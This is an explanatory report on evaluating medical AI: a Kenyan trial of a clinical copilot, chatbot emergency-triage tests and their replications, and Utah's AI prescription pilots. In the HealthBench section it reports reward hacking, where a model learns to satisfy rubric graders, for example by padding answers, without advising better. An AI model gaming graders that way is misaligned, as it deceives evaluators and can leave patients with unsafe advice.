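The split between patients seen with and without AI varied widely by clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse for reasons unrelated to the tool.

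An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic 2 | 4 in 500 (0.8%) | 11 in 1,100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 in 1,500 (2.3%) | 27 in 1,500 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because two-thirds of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's analysis avoids it by giving every clinic and officer their own underlying failure rate:

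log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × AI + clinic + officer

Here p is a patient's chance of treatment failure, and AI is 1 if the officer had the tool and 0 otherwise. The adjusted odds ratio is e^b.

Adjusting for officers is less straightforward because none of them worked both with and without the tool during the trial. The adjustment mainly stops a few busy officers from dominating the comparison. The ratio could move from 1.08 to 0.77 only if the AI group's patients were concentrated at clinics with more failures, or if a few busy officers in that group had unusually many failures.

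The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for the lopsided clinics. It is still fragile, because it rests on only 196 treatment failures, about two per officer. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that the decrease was not statistically significant, but a reader would not guess that treatment had failed in more patients in the AI group.

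### Better plans, similar prescriptions

The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% for the completeness of the notes and 71% for the treatment plan. All three results were well beyond what chance would explain.

With AI, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences for malaria drugs or childhood malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

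Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real improvement. As in the 2025 study, the notes may also have improved more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a design that can help distinguish better notes from better care. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics then assessed the plans with and without AI, not knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests, whose results do not depend on the length of the notes.

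### What officers did with red alerts

The Kenyan panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Most of these 716 unjustified responses must have been to good advice, because only 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe. Officers dismissed only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed the advice at least partly. It seems that officers often acted on part of an alert and left out something the panel thought important.

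The 71.6% may be too harsh. The panel had the notes and time to think, while NPR reports that Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. An officer may also know that a drug is out of stock or that the patient can't pay for a test. Some alerts were annoying. One officer in the 2025 study complained of a red alert for prescribing an injection, even though the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

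Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to make AI safe. The officers often failed to accept good advice, which is part of a reviewer's job along with rejecting bad advice. Giving a person the final decision kept the model from acting alone, but it also meant that patients missed much of the tool's potential benefit. An organisation that counts human review as a safeguard should measure how often reviewers accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

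A review of red alerts also leaves out the problems the tool missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of those where the diagnosis check was green. Errors were much more common after a red result, so the colours are informative, but an officer who reads green as approval will often be wrong.

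### Why outcomes barely moved

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham article that most people who visit a primary care clinic have something minor that clears up by itself. A better treatment plan for a cold makes little difference to how the patient feels two weeks later.

Other improvements in care take longer than two weeks to affect a patient's health. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom an officer had diagnosed with tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged that a blood test also showed anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis. This improved the patient's care, but if the sore throat cleared up, the trial would have recorded a success whether or not the anaemia had been diagnosed.

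A large reduction in treatment errors may prevent only a few treatment failures. The 2025 study implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one error in 20 caused a treatment failure within 14 days, the tool would prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate was five fewer, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so the result is consistent with either a benefit of this size or none.

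The trial may also have underestimated what the tool can do. Officers with and without AI worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used version 2 already. Penda's regular audits and training left less to improve than there might be elsewhere, and the researchers added no incentives to follow the alerts.

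In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji concludes that "what is easy to measure is not always what matters". That is fair, but the outcomes that matter most in primary care are rare, and so very expensive to measure.

### How many patients it takes to find a rare harm

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how small a change it is meant to detect. A standard approximation for each group is

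n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. The Kenyan researchers also multiplied their sample by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so each adds less information. On those assumptions, the totals for both groups together are roughly:

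| Change to detect | Rate per 1,000 patients | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures halve | 20 → 10 | 7,000 |
| Treatment failures fall by a quarter | 20 → 15 | 32,000 |
| Deaths double | 0.6 → 1.2 | 117,000 |
| Hospital admissions and deaths rise by a third | 3.6 → 4.8 | 137,000 |

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, and its target of 9,000 patients allowed for some being lost to follow-up. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's rate of 2.0% matched their planning assumption. Their more optimistic assumption was that a tool that only gives advice could prevent half of all failures.

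Two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial team decided not to extend the study. Bilal Mateen, one of the study's senior researchers, told NPR it would take about 139,000.

The evidence can't rule out rare harms, although the paper's abstract calls the tool safe. The odds ratio for hospital admission or death was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are consistent with the tool cutting those odds by 70% or nearly doubling them. The paper warns against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. Physicians reviewed all 33 serious events and linked none to the tool, which is somewhat reassuring. But such a review is best at finding harm that follows from a specific piece of bad advice. It would be less likely to reveal that an officer had overlooked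 something while dealing with an unimportant alert.

### Newer models

The trial tested GPT-4o with Penda's prompts, but much better models were available by the time the results came out in June 2026. In July 2025, OpenAI had reported that its o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions. AI Consult can switch to another model without being rebuilt.

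A better model might give less harmful advice and catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green. It would not necessarily help patients much, because officers already failed to act fully on most of the good advice they got. A different model might also produce more red alerts from the same prompt, and officers might start to ignore them. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and slower models that reason at length could deliver their advice after the patient has left the room.

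The trial's results therefore apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, alerts and staff. Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical, since the results were published about a year after the last enrolment. Penda could instead run a new model silently alongside the old one and have physicians review the cases where the two disagree. Outside researchers should be able to do something similar, because the trial team plans to release the anonymised notes and the model's responses from the 2,000 consultations that the panel reviewed. These tests would show whether the advice had improved, but Penda would still have to monitor how officers used it.

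## Testing a chatbot's advice on medical emergencies

AI Consult gives its advice to a clinician, who can reject it. Many more people ask a chatbot about their health directly, and nobody checks the answer before they act on it. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, reported that ChatGPT Health had failed to send patients to the emergency department in 52% of the emergency responses they tested. Those responses came from only four written cases. A later study ran the same cases on other models and found failure rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how the models had to answer.

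### How OpenAI prepared the product

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presents it as help with everyday questions, such as what a test result means, and states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Only a small group had access at first. In July the company began opening it to all US adults and let ChatGPT use the connected records in any conversation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space.

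A consumer product with that stated purpose can fall outside the device review that UpDoc went through. The disclaimer is unlikely to reassure people worried about lighter US regulation and the public's growing use of AI, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal*.

By the launch, more than 260 doctors had commented over 600,000 times on answers from OpenAI's models, including on how urgently to tell someone to see a doctor. OpenAI also worked with them to build a test called HealthBench. It has 5,000 realistic medical conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

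For each conversation, doctors wrote a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

Score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

In an invented example, someone with type 1 diabetes tells a chatbot that they have been very thirsty all day and feel sick. The chatbot's reply gives early diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin) as a possible cause. The advice is to check their glucose and ketones and see a doctor tomorrow.

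| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises possible ketoacidosis | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Tells the person to check glucose and ketones now | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Sends them to the emergency department if either is high or they can't check | +10 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests it is safe to wait until tomorrow | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer scores 9 out of a possible 27 points, or 33%, even though following it could kill the patient. HealthBench averages the scores of all the conversations, so a model can have a good average and still handle emergencies badly. Anyone relying on HealthBench to judge safety would need to see the results for emergencies separately.

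### Training and testing on the same kind of criteria

Developers can also use such criteria to train a model. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One OpenAI announcement describes "dedicated training" for health, and another, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), explains that doctors' feedback becomes grading criteria. OpenAI doesn't specify in either announcement whether it also uses those criteria as rewards in training.

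A model can learn to meet the grader's criteria without giving better advice, which researchers call reward hacking. If the test uses the same kind of criteria as the training, the test score will rise anyway. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper, examines this problem and uses HealthBench in its medical experiments. The criteria are a proxy for good advice, as spending was a proxy for need in the care-management algorithm.

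One weakness of HealthBench is that longer answers have more chances to collect points. About 76% of its criteria depend on whether the answer contains particular content, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An answer that mentions the emergency department in its ninth paragraph could meet the criterion, though a frightened reader may never get that far. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and adjusts scores for length, deducting about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers.

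GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on this adjusted scale, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company corrected on 22 September after finding a misconfigured test. OpenAI thinks differences between the best models' HealthBench scores are now close to being mostly noise, and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians do. Astra scored 64.7 on it. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access had scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

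People who use ChatGPT for free may get a weaker model, so a company's best score is a poor guide to the advice most of its users get. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a score of 44.1 on the Professional test for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models OpenAI released for ChatGPT that month.

### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 patient cases, for a total of 60 vignettes (short written cases). One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

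Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. That made 960 responses. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. They chose a single right answer for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring answers for the rest.

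The prompt resembled an exam question. It told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. If it would normally ask questions, it had to choose anyway. These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
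| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The chatbot did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It often sent people with minor complaints to a doctor, especially when the message contained no test results. The 52% in the last row, which became the headline figure, is the rate of under-triage, meaning advice that is not urgent enough.

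### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and those 64 responses concern only two illnesses:

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In the version with test results, the patient had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues consider signs of approaching respiratory failure. The chatbot's explanations often stressed that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

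One of the journal's reviewers objected, in the published peer reviews, that the 16 variants made the test look bigger than it was, because they hardly affected the answers. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

Effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette, and ρ measures how similar the responses to the same vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The four results above give a ρ of roughly 0.6. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as 64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 6.4 independent ones.

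After the reviewers questioned the sample, the team tested four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 responses were correct. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from about one in two to about one in six. Neither rate measures how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked.

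The team replied that the failures it found were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. That is a fair defence of the study as a stress test. If the doctors' answers are right, a few cases are enough to show that a dangerous failure exists, but not how common it is.

### Race, relatives and suicide alerts

The variants also served as a swap test, a method researchers have used to look for bias in other language models. Among patients who clearly needed care within 48 hours, 17.0% of the chatbot's responses about Black patients were under-triaged, compared with 14.3% of those about white patients. The rates for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the evidence is too limited to rule out bias. The confidence interval for Black patients' odds of under-triage runs from about half to more than seven times those of white patients.

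When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice clearly changed only in borderline cases, where the share of responses that differed from its usual answer rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, though Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this as most of them. Just 3 of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the doctors would accept, so the remarks mostly moved the chatbot from one acceptable answer to another.

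The suicide alerts are more worrying. ChatGPT Health was designed to show a banner with the number of a US crisis line when someone seemed at high risk. The team tested seven scenarios in which patients mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when it also included normal laboratory results, which do not affect the risk.

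In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the chatbot's suicide-prevention alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had mentioned a method, and in 23 of 96 when an actively suicidal patient had not. All 23 came from a single scenario, and the team told reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity. It is safer to call the alerts erratic, which is still a serious fault in a feature meant to prevent suicide.

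### The same cases in four formats

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the chatbot. It also said that it continually updates the chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that the chatbot would be unlikely to do better in practice, because real messages are messier than their vignettes.

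Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the exam format had affected the result. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used all 60 original vignettes, but only the version of each with a white male patient, no remark from a relative and no obstacle to care. For two of the formats, they rewrote the vignettes to sound like a patient's message without changing the facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or made the case seem more or less urgent.

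| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's message, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's message, forced letter | 84% | 21% |

Two language models graded the free-text answers by converting each one into a letter. On the four emergency vignettes, every answer to a patient's message that the graders marked as under-triage got a C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the advice was usually more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis patient with no test results, the tested models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. No letter on the scale matches that advice. The graders chose C because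 they had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions.

The 17% and the 52% are not directly comparable, because the 52% covers all 16 variants and the replication used only one. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four vignettes, or 25%. Its accuracy across all 60 vignettes was 80%, close to the other models' 82%.

The replication does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, however. With the original prompt, the other models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with test results in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health had recommended waiting in 13 of 16 responses for that patient, including the one on the matching variant. The format was the same, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The underlying model may explain it, since the Mount Sinai log lists GPT-5-mini, which is older and smaller than the leading models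 in the replication.

### Why the paper's two parts disagree

An earlier study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using 17 cases of their own, had the opposite result. Five models gave the right answer 64% of the time in the exam format and 70% when they replied freely to a patient's message.

The clearest result came from an asthma case in which the team changed only the answer format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

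Differences in the cases explain part of the disagreement. The first study used new cases, and some of its patient messages left out measurements that the exam version included. It also changed the background instructions and the answer format together. The second study kept the original facts and changed the wording and the answer format separately.

The rest comes from how advice gets turned into a letter. In the first study's asthma case, the models wrote plainly that the patient needed emergency care, so the free-text answers were easy to grade. The errors appeared when the models had to choose a letter themselves. In the second study, the free-text advice often depended on a test the patient had not yet done. The graders gave such advice a C, but the models usually chose D when they had to pick a letter for the same message.

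An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but the team now states that its evidence does not support this as a general claim. The second study cannot fully establish the cause of the difference either. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may come from a change in their advice rather than from the grading.

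### What a valid test needs

An evaluator should run the same cases in several formats and report all the results. The instructions before the question can also change how well a model answers. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician instead of simply choosing a letter, GPT-5.3 Instant's share of acceptable answers rose from 87% to 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82% to 67%. They ran this test only once per case, but Gemini's 15-point drop is large enough to take seriously.

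The test should also let the model ask questions. In the replication, 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on missing information, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, and call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. For the ketoacidosis case, one script might supply a high glucose reading if the model asks for it, and another might have the patient say they have no meter. The evaluator should grade the final advice and also check whether a patient who stopped reading after the first reply would have been safe.

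The graders also need checking, because the two language models graded 11.5% of the free-text answers to patients' messages differently. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and then looked again at 15 where the doctor's view differed from the graders' or the original study's. In all 15, the doctor agreed with at least one grader about what the chatbot had recommended, but the doctor's own opinion of the right advice fell within the original study's acceptable range in only 6. Much of the dispute in these cases was therefore about the correct answer rather than what the chatbot had advised. One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn that of the original three, who agreed closely with one another, but it does suggest that doctors from outside the research team should check the answer key before anyone publishes a failure rate.

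Comparisons need to use the same vignettes and the same variants, and the sample needs to cover many different emergencies. To estimate a miss rate of around 10% to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 140 independent cases, and sixteen versions of the same asthma attack would not count as sixteen of them.

Even a test that met all these conditions would use written patient cases, whereas real people may leave out a symptom or ignore the advice. Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions an earlier UK study with a different design, in which ordinary chatbots usually gave users the wrong level of urgency. Showing that a chatbot improves people's health would take an outcome trial like the one in Kenya.

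### Later tests

OpenAI has since replaced the models that ChatGPT uses for health questions, so the Mount Sinai results apply to an old version. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that doctors had compared 3,500 responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and other doctors. They judged that the new model missed warning signs or failed to refer people for care less often than the older models or the other doctors did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and used representative health conversations, so it is weak evidence about rare emergencies.

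Newer models have not improved on every measure. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on the same kind of test. These tests measure the quality of the model's replies, so they don't show whether the crisis banner now appears when it should. Mount Sinai's researchers plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and other consumer tools, and to add children's care, medication safety and languages other than English.

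## Prescribing by AI in Utah, with oversight withdrawn in stages

Since January 2026 Utah has been testing AI systems that may eventually prescribe without a doctor's involvement. At first, doctors check every prescription before it goes out. Later they check each one afterwards, and finally they check only a sample. Oversight is meant to decrease as a system builds a good record. But the records Utah requires are short, and a system with a clean one could still cause serious harm at a rate few patients would accept.

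### A waiver in return for data

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends particular rules for a company for a limited time and monitors the results. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, applied to automate prescription renewals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber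 on the AI's renewals. The waiver covered 12 months from signing and could be extended once, by up to a year. Either the office or Doctronic could end it at any time.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The main safeguard is therefore Utah's agreement rather than an FDA review like UpDoc's.

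### How a renewal works

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks how well the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
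4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It escalates complex, contradictory or worrying cases to a doctor.

The AI can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including ibuprofen, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and kidney tests are relevant to patients taking it, according to the same memo.

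### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The first threshold is 250 patients in total, across all nine classes of drug on the list. Requiring 250 renewals in each class would have meant 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, a few common drugs will probably account for most of the reviews, and doctors may see no renewals for some of the others.

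Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The article also reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after Doctronic's partnership with the state began.

Even after reaching 250 patients, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the first phase can end, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it does not say what level any of these figures must reach.

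### Two figures for agreement

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors, who worked with Doctronic, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. They considered the remaining escalations too cautious. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

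| | Doctor would renew | Doctor saw a reason to hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The real sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare, and neither article gives the number of cases.

The data sheet also gives a different measure, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors accepted, which was 97%. The second doctor looked at a case when the first wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and thought the renewal was appropriate in about two-thirds of these cases.

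The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. Some disagreement is normal, though. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

Neither figure measures how well the AI identifies requests that need a doctor. Doctronic's AI matched the doctors' judgement in 848 of 1,000 cases. A program that approved every request would have matched it in 742, assuming the doctors would have renewed every prescription whose escalation they called too cautious. The first doctor saw a reason to hold back on 258 requests, and the AI escalated 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. Sensitivity rises to about 90% if the objections that the second doctor rejected are left out.

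Sensitivity could fall as the company changes the system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations, but the system could also approve some of the 193 requests it was right to escalate. The completed reviews would also be weaker evidence about the new version. The state's office wrote in the data sheet that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

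### Why agreement is not the same as safety

The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI doesn't find out that a patient has been fainting, it may renew an unsuitable blood pressure drug, and a doctor who reads the conversation may agree. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril but the AI can't.

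A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, and the Kenyan trial showed that clinicians often respond poorly to an AI's advice. A stronger test would have doctors question some patients themselves and decide those cases without seeing the recommendation.

The rate of agreement between AI and clinicians also depends on which decisions are compared. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. The company's founders were among the researchers, and the study did not test renewals.

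About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

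This record is reassuring about the AI and the doctors together, but it is weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor had authorised every renewal. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only the harm it "becomes aware" of, and does not require it to contact every patient later. The company might never find out if a patient had a bleed six weeks after renewing a blood thinner.

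### Nolla's shorter schedule

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

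Nolla's task is harder in one way, because no doctor has already decided that the drug suits the patient. But the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a mistake with one of these is less likely to be fatal than one with a blood thinner. A lower threshold is therefore easier to defend for Nolla than it would be for Doctronic.

### What a clean record can show

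Suppose each patient has the same chance, p, of serious harm. The probability that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. It gives the following limits for the two pilots, assuming that doctors find no serious harm:

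| Point in the pilot | Patients reviewed | Upper bound | Serious harms per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of first stage | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| Doctronic, end of phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| Nolla, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| Doctronic, end of phase two | 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, so the true rates could be far lower, even zero. If doctors found one serious harm, the bound would rise to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.9% after 250 patients.

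As long as doctors can still stop a prescription, they need to count the AI's dangerous recommendations as well as actual injuries. The formula assumes that they notice every dangerous recommendation and injury. If they noticed only half, the bound after 250 patients would double to 2.4%. The formula also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, which may not be true if the company adds drugs or the first users are unusually healthy.

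The bound is also much weaker for any particular type of drug. If Doctronic's first 250 patients were spread evenly across the nine classes, each class would have about 28. Even if none of those 28 patients were harmed, the true harm rate could still be 10%. That is a serious limitation for blood thinners and a good reason to set separate thresholds for the riskier classes.

Sampling in phase three will not make up for this quickly. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. A doctor reviews a renewal outside the sample only if the AI flags it or the patient or pharmacist asks for a review.

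### What rate would be acceptable?

The right comparison is with what would happen to the same patients without the AI. Some would get an ordinary renewal, which has its own risks, and others would run out of their medicine. Let a be the risk of serious harm from an AI renewal, d the risk from an ordinary renewal, m the risk from going without the drug, and g the share of patients who would go without. The AI does less harm overall if

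a < (1 − g) × d + g × m

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.1%, m is 1% and one patient in ten would otherwise go without. The limit is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. Showing that the AI is below this limit would take a clean record in about 1,600 patients, more than Doctronic's first two phases combined. If half the patients would otherwise go without, the limit rises to 0.55% and about 550 patients would be enough.

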